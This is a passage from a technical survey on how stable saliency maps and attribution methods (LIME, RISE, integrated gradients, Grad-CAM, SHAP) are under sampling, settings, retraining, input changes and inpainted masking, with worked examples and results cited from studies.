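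| Masks | Standard error of the difference | Chance that a run reverses the order | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 27% | 39% |
| 4,000 | 0.008 | 11% | 19% |
| 16,000 | 0.004 | 0.7% | 1.3% |

A region that scores far above the others has a stable rank after a modest number of masks, while the order of regions with middling scores can take tens of thousands of masks to settle. Sampling error also looks different across methods. A RISE map is a weighted sum of masks with gradual edges, so its error is smooth and appears as faint patches, which a viewer could mistake for evidence more easily than speckle.

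The error in LIME's regression coefficients also falls with the square root of the number of samples, but LIME gives little weight to copies of the image that have lost many segments, so the effective number of samples is smaller than the number drawn. If 100 of 1,000 copies carried nearly all the weight, the error would be roughly that of 100 equally weighted copies, which is about three times the error with 1,000.

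*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling around the input as a source of uncertainty in LIME, and warns that uncertain explanations also raise doubts about the model itself. The warning doesn't hold for simple reruns, because the model stays the same and only the explanation varies. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), Slack and colleagues found that the random noise and the number of samples affect LIME's scores enough to change the ranking of important features considerably. Fixing the random seed makes every run identical, which hides the sampling error without reducing it.

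### Mask size, segments and other settings

In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) varied one setting at a time and measured how much the saliency maps changed. They tested seven methods on 1,735 photographs that all four of their networks classified correctly. The networks were standard versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 and "robust" versions of both, trained to ignore small, deliberately misleading changes to pixels. They compared the maps by Spearman correlation, SSIM and the correlation of their local edge directions. They also scored each map on the deletion and insertion tests and on how well it located the object.

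The size of the occluding square had the clearest effect. Bansal and colleagues slid squares 5 to 53 pixels wide across two images of a tennis ball on a black background. The ball was 84 pixels wide in one image and 19 in the other. For the large ball, squares of up to 29 pixels gave blank maps, because hiding a small part of the ball hardly changed the class score. For the small ball, large squares gave maps that highlighted an area bigger than the ball.

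The square has to match the size of the object, which the user generally doesn't know in advance. This problem comes from the method, so it should affect newer networks too.

Changing the square's size by one pixel, from 53 to 52 or 54, left the maps almost identical by SSIM, but for the standard networks the localisation score varied by about 10% of its mean. The score presumably depends on a cut-off that decides which pixels count as highlighted, so a tiny change in the map can move the boundary of the highlighted area. Conclusions drawn from a map can therefore vary even when the map itself is stable.

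LIME's main setting is the number of segments. Bansal and colleagues averaged the insertion score over all the images and found that this average varied 130.5 times as much when they changed the number of segments as when they changed the random seed. This ratio overstates the difference for a single image. If seed errors are independent from image to image, averaging over 1,735 images shrinks them by a factor of about 42, while changing the segmentation can shift many images' scores in the same direction. Bansal and colleagues also point out that the average accuracy reported for a whole dataset does not show how much individual explanations vary.

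The number of noisy copies in SmoothGrad controls only the sampling error. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so it is four times as large with 50 copies as with 800. Bansal and colleagues agree with Smilkov and colleagues that the maps can look stable beyond 50 copies, but found that the pixel values still changed. The difference between the maps from 50 and 800 copies was more than five times as large for ResNet-50 as for its robust version.

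Meaningful Perturbation, another of the seven methods, searches for the smallest area that must be blurred to bring the class score close to zero. The blurred content replaces the original, so choosing the blur radius means choosing a baseline. As Bansal and colleagues increased the radius, the maps for ResNet-50 became noisier and sparser, while those for its robust version became smoother and more concentrated. A user comparing the two networks could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the radius. Changing the radius affected the average insertion score 16.6 times as much as changing the random seed did, and changing the number of search steps affected it 74 times as much.

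Robust training made gradient-based maps and Meaningful Perturbation less sensitive to settings, but it didn't consistently help LIME or occlusion. Bansal and colleagues suggest that robustly trained networks tolerate small changes to pixels but not the loss of whole patches. These networks were also less accurate on ImageNet, where the robust ResNet-50 scored 56% and the standard one 76%.

### How the baseline changes a correct answer

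With integrated gradients, changing the baseline can change how features rank, even when the attributions are computed exactly. For min(1, x₁ + x₂) at the input (1, 1), the baseline (0, 0) gives both features 0.5. With the baseline (0, 0.5), the straight line to the input passes through the points (α, 0.5 + 0.5α), where the features sum to 0.5 + 1.5α, so the function stops rising at α = 1/3. Each partial derivative therefore averages 1/3 along the line. The first feature changes by 1 and scores 1/3, while the second changes by 0.5 and scores 1/6.

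The baseline (0.5, 0) reverses these scores, and the baseline (1, 0) makes both 0, because the output there is already 1. The scores satisfy completeness in every case, so checking their sum can't show whether the baseline was sensible.

Like gradient times input, integrated gradients gives a score of zero to any pixel that matches the baseline's colour. For a dark tumour on a pale background, changing the baseline from white to black could therefore erase the tumour, the part a doctor most wants to see, from the map.

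An average of the maps from several baselines still depends on which baselines were chosen. The same is true of patch sizes and segmentations. A user can report how much the map varies over a reasonable range of settings, but has to judge which range is reasonable for the question, because taking more samples can't determine it.

### Retraining image classifiers

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured how much a saliency map depends on randomness in training. They trained 30 copies of ResNet18, a small residual network, on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Each copy started with different random weights and was trained on the images in a different random order. The copies had similar accuracy, between 87.4% and 89.1%.

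For each test image, they computed the mean map μ over the 30 networks and a map σ of each pixel's standard deviation. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the overall size of the two:

SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels. For the plain gradient the ratio was 0.59, so the part that changed from network to network was about 70% larger than the part they shared. The ratio also gives an estimate of the cosine similarity between two networks' maps, which is 1 for maps with the same pattern and 0 for unrelated ones. Its expected value is about SNR²/(1 + SNR²). The last column of the table gives these estimates for ResNet18.

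| Method | SNR, VGG19 | SNR, ResNet18 | SNR, ResNet101 | Approximate similarity of two ResNet18 maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Plain gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| SmoothGrad on integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
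| Grad-CAM, earlier layer | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 | 0.85 |

SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, is the least repeatable method here. Even its ratio is higher than chance, which would be about 1/√30, or 0.18, for 30 unrelated maps with an average of zero. The networks therefore share some evidence, but for most methods a single network's map shows it poorly.

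Grad-CAM at the last layer did best by a wide margin, though the measure probably favours it. Standard Grad-CAM sets negative scores to zero, so its maps have a positive mean even if their high scores fall in unrelated places, whereas positive and negative gradients cancel out. Methods such as LIME draw random samples, so their ratios also include the sampling error described above. Woerl and colleagues also compared the methods by SSIM on four images and got a similar ranking, except that LIME did somewhat worse.

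The random starting weights cause only part of this variation. When Woerl and colleagues gave every copy the same starting weights, the ratio for the plain gradient rose only from 0.69 to 0.83, and the networks still highlighted different places, so the order of the training images is enough to change the map. A slower, more conventional training procedure gave a ratio of 0.79, so the effect isn't limited to fast training.

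The ratios also depended on the network's design. On small pictures of clothing, wider networks had higher ratios and deeper ones had lower. Adding non-linear steps such as ReLUs lowered the ratios most. The simplest linear classifiers had by far the highest ratios, which makes sense because their training problem is convex, so different runs can't settle in separate local minima.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, carried out a similar test on chest X-rays. They trained an InceptionV3 network twice on each of two tasks, detecting a collapsed lung and detecting pneumonia. For each task, they used SSIM to compare the two networks' maps from eight methods. For the collapsed lung, only two methods scored above 0.5. SmoothGrad had the lowest score, 0.18, and XRAI, which rates whole segments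 of the image, had the highest, 0.64. For pneumonia, SmoothGrad was again lowest, at 0.27, and XRAI highest, at 0.84.

For comparison, Arun and colleagues also trained pairs of networks on doctors' markings to locate the abnormality. The maps of the collapsed lung from one such pair agreed at 0.98. This is a demanding standard, because both networks had learned to reproduce the same outlines, while the classifiers were trained without being shown where the abnormality was. Despite their agreement, the two networks were not very accurate, and their average precision in locating the collapsed lung was only 0.40 out of 1.

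The study used only two networks per task, so its ranking of the methods is rough. XRAI ranked first, but its maps stayed too similar even after Arun and colleagues replaced all the network's weights with random ones. Some of its repeatability must therefore come from the image rather than from what the network learned.

### Correlated features in tabular data

Some disagreement between retrained models is unavoidable when features carry the same information. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved this for rankings of features by their overall importance to a model. Their experiments use mainly tabular data, where each column has a fixed meaning, rather than images or signals. They ask for three properties:

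- **Faithful:** whenever a model relies more on feature j than on feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that training could produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking decides every pair, with no ties.

When features are collinear (strongly correlated), no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. The proof takes two such features, j and k, and two models that rely on them in opposite orders. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say j above k. A stable ranking must then place j above k for both models, but one of the models relies more on k, so the ranking is not faithful to that model. Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof by computer.

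The proof assumes that training can produce two such models, which Caraker and colleagues justify with a symmetry argument. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles inside a model gives another equally accurate model with the two importance scores swapped. Real features are rarely interchangeable, and correlation alone doesn't make them so. In a set of breast cancer measurements, the largest perimeter and the largest area of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order of importance differed in 48% of pairs of models. Two other features with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance switched order in only 2% of pairs.

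Caraker and colleagues compared types of model on the same data, whose 30 features form 435 pairs. They call a pair unstable if the order of its two features differs in more than 10% of model comparisons. There were 162 unstable pairs (37%) in XGBoost, which builds a sequence of decision trees, and 380 (87%) in neural networks.

They also checked how much of the neural networks' instability came from sampling in the explanation method, a version of SHAP that compares each input with random background examples. They kept one network fixed and repeated the explanation 20 times with different background examples. Only 11% of pairs were unstable with 50 background examples, and 4% with 200, so most of the instability came from differences between the trained networks.

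However, the 37% and 87% overstate the effect of the random seed, because each seed also changed which patients were in the training and test sets. When Caraker and colleagues fixed both sets for XGBoost, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%. They don't report this correction for neural networks. The counts also include many pairs in which both features are unimportant, so their order matters little.

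The theorem doesn't directly cover a saliency map of one photograph, since a pixel position has no fixed meaning from image to image. But neighbouring pixels usually carry nearly the same information, as do neighbouring time steps. Retrained networks are therefore unlikely to rank them in exactly the same order, and this alone may explain a low pixel-by-pixel rank correlation.

### When saliency reflects the starting weights

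An extreme case comes from a dataset of 13 coral samples. In *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?*, Victor (2026) used gradient saliency to select 1,300 of 90,579 molecular measurements for predicting which corals had suffered heat stress. Victor measured the overlap between the selected subsets on an index where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means identical subsets.

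Across random seeds, the index was between 0.00 and 0.06. It rose to between 0.13 and 0.30 when the starting weights were the same but the training samples differed, so the starting weights affected the selection more than the choice of samples did. This is likely because Victor computed the saliency scores after only 20 small training steps, when the weights had barely moved. Random subsets of the same size predicted heat stress about as well, so the selected measurements can't be treated as biological markers.

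This result replaces the finding in earlier versions of the paper that a pipeline built on saliency selection made training more stable. Victor traced that finding to an evaluation error and withdrew it. The study used 13 samples, so it provides little evidence about classifiers trained on thousands of images, but it shows that a saliency method can return a confident-looking list when the network has learned very little about individual features.

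### Stable summaries of unstable maps

A summary of many saliency maps can stay stable even when individual maps vary. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, a method for detecting whether a classifier relies on a shortcut, such as using a person's gender to predict hair colour. OSCAR divides every saliency map into the same regions, ranks the regions within each image and takes each region's median rank over the test set to produce a single profile for the whole model.

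Achara and colleagues compare the profiles of the model under test, a model trained to predict gender, and a model trained on balanced data. They use a partial correlation to measure how much the first two profiles agree beyond what the balanced model would explain. When they retrained all three models with different seeds, this correlation stayed nearly constant for ResNet50 and InceptionV3. They found similar stability in a vision transformer over 100 seeds.

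Pooling many images is a plausible reason. If a seed's effect on each map were independent across images, averaging over 1,000 test images would shrink it by a factor of about 32, by the same square-root law as for masks, and taking a median would shrink it similarly. Pooling would not remove a network's consistent bias toward one region. The result therefore suggests that much of the variation between seeds is specific to individual images.

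This evidence supports a narrower claim than that saliency is stable across seeds. Achara and colleagues tested correlations between models' profiles, not the maps themselves, and present the results as plots without a numerical measure of spread. Their convolutional networks all started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, so they had much more in common than the networks in Woerl and colleagues' experiment, which started from random weights. The faces were also roughly aligned, which OSCAR needs because otherwise a region would contain an eye in one image and background in the next. Stability also depended on the combination of network and method. VGG16 gave steadier results with LRP than with Grad-CAM, while MobileNetV3 was steadier with Grad-CAM.

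### Is disagreement between retrained models an error?

If two features always have the same value in the training data, three networks could learn the functions x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 and make identical predictions on that data. At the input (1, 1) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). Each map is correct for its network, so a method that gave the same map for all three would be wrong about at least two. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that explanations don't have to agree across models, although they consider some agreement desirable.

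Other disagreements are clearly caused by the method. DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that produce the same output for every input, as in the example from Sundararajan and colleagues. The plain gradient can't do this, because it depends only on the function the network computes. But two networks that behave almost identically can still have very different gradients. For example, adding 0.001·sin(1000x) to a function of one feature changes its value by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 1. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline would change by no more than 0.001.

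Whether the variation is a problem also depends on what the user wants to explain. An engineer checking a deployed classifier needs a map of that classifier, so it doesn't matter that another training run would have used different evidence. It does matter to a researcher who trains a classifier to find out which tissue features predict a tumour's growth. Woerl and colleagues, who have this second use in mind, conclude that saliency methods tend to capture information about the model and not about the phenomenon it models, so a map from a single network is weak evidence about the disease. This argument is sound, but it doesn't count against the methods as explanations of a particular network.

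Masking can help to tell real disagreement between two networks from error. Suppose one network's map highlights a dog's head and the other's highlights its body. If hiding the head lowers the first network's class score much more than the second's, and hiding the body does the reverse, the networks rely on different evidence. If both networks respond similarly to both masks, the difference between the maps probably has little to do with how they classify the image. Woerl and colleagues inspected maps from many networks and thought that the variation came partly from networks focusing on different features of a class and partly from background noise. They did not test this by masking, so how much each contributes is unknown.

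## Why a slight change to the input can change the map

A slight change to the input can change the map even when the network, the saliency method and its settings stay fixed. For example, the function min(1, x₁ + x₂) has output 0.99 and gradient (1, 1) at (0.5, 0.49). Raising x₂ to 0.51 increases the output by only about 1%, to 1, but the gradient becomes (0, 0). The plain gradient map therefore changes from equal, nonzero scores for the two features to zero for both.

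Other methods can be much steadier at the same point. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients scores change only from (0.5, 0.49) to about (0.495, 0.505). The method averages the slope along the whole line from the baseline to the input, and only the last hundredth of that line is flat.

### Measuring stability around one input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, start from the idea that similar inputs should have similar explanations. They divide the change in the map by the change in the input, and take the largest ratio over all inputs x′ within a small distance of x:

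local Lipschitz estimate = max ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Φ(x) is the map for input x, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The name comes from Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a function can change. No formula gives the maximum, so a computer tries many nearby points and keeps the largest ratio. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 evaluations per input, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. Tiny changes are meaningless for categorical data such as criminal records, so for such data they compared each case with similar real cases. They don't consider any single value ideal and use the ratio only to compare methods.

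Max-sensitivity leaves out the division:

max-sensitivity = max ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖, over all x′ within distance r of x

Yeh and colleagues estimate max-sensitivity by drawing random points within a set distance of the input and keeping the largest change in the map. They prefer it to the Lipschitz ratio, which can be infinite for the gradient of a ReLU network, because max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the saliency scores do. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (Löffler, Lai and colleagues, 2022) uses max-sensitivity to test saliency maps of time series.

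Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, divide by the change in the model's output instead:

relative output stability = max ‖(Φ(x) − Φ(x′)) / Φ(x)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

Here, h(x) denotes the logits. The numerator divides the change in each feature's score by its original score, so that methods with different scales can be compared. Agarwal and colleagues use only points x′ with the same predicted class as x, and they replace very small denominators with a fixed minimum. Despite the measure's name, a higher value means a less stable map. Two companion measures divide by the relative change in the input or in the network's internal activations. To estimate all three, they took 100 cases from tables of credit, bail and income records and made 50 slightly altered copies of each.

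The measures behave very differently in the two-feature example. The table applies each formula to a single pair of points on either side of the crease where x₁ + x₂ = 1:

| Measure | Divides the change in the map by | (0.5, 0.49) to (0.5, 0.51) | (0.5, 0.4999) to (0.5, 0.5001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | Distance between the inputs | 71 | 7,071 |
| Max-sensitivity | Nothing | 1.41 | 1.41 |
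| Relative output stability | Change in the output | 141 | 14,142 |

As the points approach the crease, both ratios grow without limit, even though the map changes by the same amount each time. Max-sensitivity avoids this but depends heavily on the radius. At (0.5, 0.49), it is 0 for any radius below 0.007 (the distance to the crease) and 1.41 for any larger radius. It also depends on scale, so multiplying every score by ten makes max-sensitivity ten times larger.

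Relative output stability also has a problem when the input moves from (0.5, 0.51) back to (0.5, 0.49), because the original scores are zero and the percentage change is undefined. Many pixels in an image score close to zero, and those pixels could dominate the result.

Dividing by a small distance also magnifies sampling error. Two runs of LIME on the same input give different maps, so two almost identical inputs can produce a very large ratio even if the input change had no effect. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found masking methods less stable than gradient methods, and sampling error may account for part of that difference.

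### How the class score can stay level while the gradient turns

A gradient map is a list of slopes, so it changes wherever the slopes do. For a small change δ to the input, calculus gives two approximations:

change in class score ≈ ∇f · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

change in gradient ≈ Hδ

The gradient of the class score f is ∇f. The Hessian matrix, H, holds the second derivatives of f, which describe how fast each component of the gradient changes as each feature changes. This rate of change is the curvature of f. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, point out that a linear model has no curvature, so its gradient is the same for every input.

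If the step δ is at right angles to the gradient, the term ∇f · δ is zero. The change in the class score then shrinks with the square of the step size, while the change in the gradient shrinks only in proportion to the step size. With a curvature of 100 and a step of 0.01, the class score changes by 0.005 and the gradient by 1. Similarly, someone walking around a hill at constant height stays level while the uphill direction keeps turning. Many such steps are possible, because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, which leaves 150,527 independent directions at right angles to the gradient.

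A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and changes abruptly at the boundaries between pieces. The function max(x₁, x₂) is a simple example. Its output is 0.51 at both (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51), but its gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second, so the most important feature changes from x₁ to x₂.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, turned this into a bound. Inputs with the same class score form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it, so the gradient turns as the surface bends. For two points p and q on the surface,

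‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| × d(p, q)

where n is the gradient scaled to length 1, λ is the surface's largest curvature in the neighbourhood, and d is the length of the shortest path from p to q along the surface.

For max(x₁, x₂), the points with output 0.51 form a right-angled corner. Rounding the corner into an arc of radius 0.01 gives a curvature of 1/0.01 = 100. The arc is 0.0157 long, so the upper bound on the change in the gradient is 1.57. The actual change is 1.41, because the gradient turns through a right angle. The path along a bent surface can also be much longer than the straight line between its ends, so inputs that look nearly identical may be far apart along the surface.

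An unrounded corner has infinite curvature, so the bound places no limit on a ReLU network. Dombrowski and colleagues proved the bound for networks that replace each ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve with an adjustable sharpness β. The largest curvature is then at most β times a constant that depends on the weights, so lowering β tightens the limit, which is why smoothing can help. The theorem also requires the gradient to stay above some minimum length. This excludes min(1, x₁ + x₂), where the gradient keeps its direction until it vanishes, so saturation can change a map even when the surface doesn't bend.

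### Early experiments on photographs

These experiments used networks that are now old, but showed how large the effect can be. Ghorbani and colleagues tested the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified correctly. They limited how far any pixel value could change, then compared the maps from before and after the change by rank correlation and by how many of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels they shared.

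Random changes of size 8, presumably on a scale from 0 to 255, reduced the average overlap to below 30% for all three methods. Changes chosen to disturb the map reduced the overlap and the rank correlation much further. They never altered the predicted class and barely affected the network's confidence. In a photograph of a truck, the high scores moved to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb, as expected, since it averages gradients.

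Two maps with a 30% overlap in their top 1,000 pixels still have a good deal in common, since two unrelated maps of about 50,000 pixels would share only about 2%. Overlap is also a strict measure, because a high score that moves to the next pixel counts as lost. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the shift in a map's centre of mass matched the visible change better than either of their main measures.

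Dombrowski and colleagues tested whether slightly altering an image could make its map resemble a chosen, unrelated map. They used VGG-16 and 100 images for each of six methods, including gradient methods, guided backpropagation and LRP. In every case, the altered image looked nearly the same as the original and kept its class, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001. But the altered image's map closely resembled that of a different photograph, so a picture of a dog could have the map of a cat picture. Results were similar for three other networks.

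Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give a similar example from a ResNet. The network assigned "bull mastiff" a probability of 0.7308 for a photograph and 0.7307 for a nearly indistinguishable version, but the gradient maps for the two images were very different.

These results show that an unchanged class score is not evidence of a stable map. Most of the dramatic cases came from a deliberate search, so the results don't establish how often such changes occur in ordinary images.

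### Random noise and worst-case changes

A worst-case change to the input can alter the map far more than random noise, even when both change every pixel by the same amount. Ghorbani and colleagues explain this with a score of the form g(w · x), a weighted sum of the pixels passed through a curved function g. The change in the gradient depends on how much the weighted sum moves. With d pixel values and weights of equal size, changing each value by ε in a random direction typically moves the sum by ε√d times the size of a weight, because most of the effects cancel. If all the effects add up, the sum moves by εd times that size, which is 388 times as far for an input of 150,528 values.

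The simple model can't explain why the ranking of pixels changes, because all its scores grow or shrink by the same factor and the map looks the same after rescaling. Rankings change only when the network combines several such units, as in max(x₁, x₂), which takes two or more ReLUs. Ghorbani and colleagues note that, in the simple model, the direction that changes the map most also changes the prediction most. In 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, the direction that changed the map most was roughly at right angles to the one that changed the prediction most. This helps explain how the map can change while the prediction stays the same, although any two unrelated directions in a space of 3,072 values would also be nearly at right angles.

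Max-sensitivity is a worst case by definition, but a few random samples are unlikely to find it. The usual estimate is therefore a measure of random noise and a lower bound on the true maximum. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, estimate it from three samples per image. They compared 13 methods on eight networks, using 1,000 photographs. The table gives mean values for seven of the methods on four of the networks, with lower values for more stable maps:

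| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.770 | 2.692 | 1.240 | 0.930 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.887 | 1.110 | 1.114 | 1.745 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.242 | 0.699 | 0.638 | 0.299 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.273 | 1.939 | 0.204 | 1.700 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.189 | 17.176 | 0.206 | 1.677 |
| RISE | 0.327 | 0.186 | 0.273 | 0.220 |
| LIME | 1.312 | 1.677 | 1.896 | 1.629 |

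ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and the others are vision transformers. In ViT-B/16, every patch of the image can use information from every other patch. Swin-B restricts this to local windows, and EfficientViT-B2 uses linear attention, an approximation that needs less computation. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, was the most stable method on ResNet-50 and the least stable on ViT-B/16. A few extreme images inflate its ViT-B/16 mean of 17.176, and Nishankar and colleagues advise using medians in such cases. Even so, stability depends on both the method and the network, so a ranking of methods from one network may not hold for another. The networks also differ in size, so the table can't show how much of the difference in stability comes from their design.

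Attention rollout, which is not in the table, traces how information passes between patches through the layers. It had the lowest value on ViT-B/16, 0.090. However, its highest-scored pixel fell inside the box around the object in 64% of images, compared with about 61% for a random pixel, so its stability is little evidence that it is useful.

Noise can also change the prediction, which makes differences between maps hard to interpret. In *Rethinking Robustness* (2025), Kiourti, Singh and colleagues added random noise of up to 0.05 per value to a CIFAR-10 image, and their network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. At 0.06, it misclassified 85%. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) therefore uses only noisy images that keep their predicted class. Even for these images, the structural similarity between the original and noisy maps fell quickly as the noise increased in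 ordinarily trained networks.

Adversarial training, which trains a network to withstand misleading changes to its input, slowed this decline but could worsen relative output stability. A likely reason is that such training makes the logits change less, so the same change in the map is divided by a smaller number. The two measures can therefore give opposite results on whether the maps became more stable.

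For worst-case input changes, *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) again links the sensitivity of gradient maps to curvature. It finds that in standard vision transformers, this sensitivity depends on how widely each patch spreads its attention over the others. Curvature is thus still the main explanation for this sensitivity in networks much newer than those in the early experiments.

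### A shift that the network cancels out

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested an input change that does not affect the classifier's output. They trained a small network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every value and made a second network by adjusting the biases in the first layer to cancel the shift. The two networks have the same weights and give the same output for corresponding images. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable saliency method should give both the same map, a requirement they call input invariance.

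Suppose two classifiers each take a single pixel x as input. The first computes 2x. The second computes 2x + 2, but its input is lowered by 1, so a pixel of 0.8 becomes −0.2 and both outputs are 1.6. The plain gradient passes the test because it is 2 in both networks. Gradient times input fails because it gives 1.6 for the first and −0.4 for the second.

Whether integrated gradients passes depends on the baseline. With a baseline of zero, it gives the same 1.6 and −0.4 and fails. With each dataset's darkest value as the baseline (0 in the first and −1 in the second), it gives 1.6 both times and passes. Kindermans and colleagues found the same with the full network. LRP, which implicitly uses zero as its reference, also failed. SmoothGrad had the same outcome as the method it averaged.

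Using zero as the baseline weakens the test as a criticism of integrated gradients, because zero stands for black in the first dataset and white in the second, so the two maps compare the digit with different things. Kindermans and colleagues then shifted the images by a chequered pattern instead of a constant. The uniform dark baseline now failed as well, and the pattern appeared in the map. But the equivalent of black in the shifted data is the pattern itself, not a uniform image. If the baseline moves with the data, the difference between input and baseline, x − x′, stays the same and integrated gradients passes the test for any shift.

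The criticism is stronger for gradient times input, whose baseline is always zero. It also matters in practice for integrated gradients, because image preprocessing often subtracts a mean. A zero baseline then represents the mean colour, and someone who thinks it represents black will misread the map.

### Should a map be stable where the model is not?

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the differences between their maps to the fragility of the network, not to the saliency methods. The gradient correctly describes the network's sensitivity at both the original and the altered image. Agarwal and colleagues likewise argue that an explanation should vary where the model's behaviour does. They trained a small network on two rings of points and found that slightly altered points kept their predicted class, but their internal activations came to resemble those of the other class. A map that stayed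 the same for these points could hide a real difference in how the network reached its answer.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that how stable a map should be depends on its purpose, as it did with retrained networks. A map used for debugging may include background noise that affects the network, but a map used to study the phenomenon behind the data may have to be even more stable than the model.

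Kiourti and colleagues tried to separate the saliency method's instability from the model's by comparing maps only for inputs that the model treats as similar. The altered input must be close to the original, and so must its logit for the predicted class. For each image, they trained a generative network to produce such inputs. They compared well-trained networks with poorly trained ones on digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. An older sensitivity measure ranked the saliency methods differently depending on how well the network was trained, while their measure ranked them the same way for both.

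A consistent order is useful, but it doesn't show that the measure isolates the method's effect. Kiourti and colleagues allowed the logit to differ by up to 5 in their experiments. If the other logits stay fixed, a difference of 5 multiplies the odds between two classes by about 148, so the model's outputs for these inputs can differ greatly. Even requiring identical outputs wouldn't isolate the method's effect. The two points of max(x₁, x₂) have the same output but different gradients, and that difference comes entirely from the function. Relative output stability has the same weakness, because it penalises the gradient most heavily when the output doesn't change.

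Much of the disagreement is about how large a change a map should cover. Sarpong and Commey describe a tension between fidelity at a single point and fidelity averaged over a neighbourhood. At (0.5, 0.51), the gradient of min(1, x₁ + x₂) is (0, 0), which is correct for a tiny change. But it wrongly predicts no change if both features are set to 0, when the output falls from 1 to 0. At (0.5, 0.49), the gradient is (1, 1), which correctly predicts a fall of 0.99.

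Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that if a map changes much more than the function does around an input, then at some nearby input the map must poorly predict the effect of larger changes to the input.

The case for requiring stability is therefore strong when people read a map as a guide to what would happen if parts of the input were missing, as they usually do with heatmaps, but weak when they want the local slope. Comparing only the maps or their top-scored features can't show which kind of change has occurred. For max(x₁, x₂), occlusion gives (0.01, 0) at (0.51, 0.50) and (0, 0.01) at (0.50, 0.51). The scores are small because either feature can almost replace the other, but a heatmap scaled to its own maximum would show the same complete reversal as the gradient.

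## Filling removed regions with generated content

Masking methods must fill the regions they remove, and a grey, black or blurred patch can push the image out of distribution. The class score may then fall because of the patch rather than the missing feature. Inpainting instead uses a generative model to fill the gap with content that fits the surroundings. The same models can be used to test a finished saliency map by replacing the part of the image it highlights, but the methods below use them to produce the map.

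### How a patch can mislead

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) illustrates the problem using a photograph of a freight car, to which a ResNet-50 gave a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered this to 0.391, while using LIME to grey out segments of the background, leaving the car visible, lowered it to 0.003. These drops would suggest that the background matters far more than the car. When the same regions were filled with inpainted content instead, the probabilities were 0.840 and 0.898, respectively. However, the inpainter had redrawn the missing part of the car, so the 0.840 does not show how the classifier responds when that part is absent.

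Agarwal and Nguyen also collected 100,000 of LIME's greyed-out copies, made from 200 photographs. The network labelled about a fifth of them "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-woods" (a mushroom), whatever the original photograph showed. These are three of its 1,000 classes, so the network was evidently responding to the grey mosaic.

A patch can also remove too little, since a grey patch in the shape of a bird still shows the bird's shape. Agarwal and Nguyen altered the area inside the bird's outline in 1,000 photographs in four ways and had another network classify the results. The network correctly classified 92.3% of the original photographs, 26.4% after blurring, 13.3% after greying out, 8.9% after inpainting and 4.4% after adding random noise. Noise gave the lowest accuracy, but it can also disrupt the prediction by being unusual, so it isn't necessarily the best way to remove a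 bird.

### Averaging over plausible fillings

Ideally, the class score without a region would be the average score over everything that could plausibly have been there:

f(x without r) = E[f(x′ᵣ, x₋ᵣ)], with x′ᵣ drawn from p(xᵣ | x₋ᵣ)

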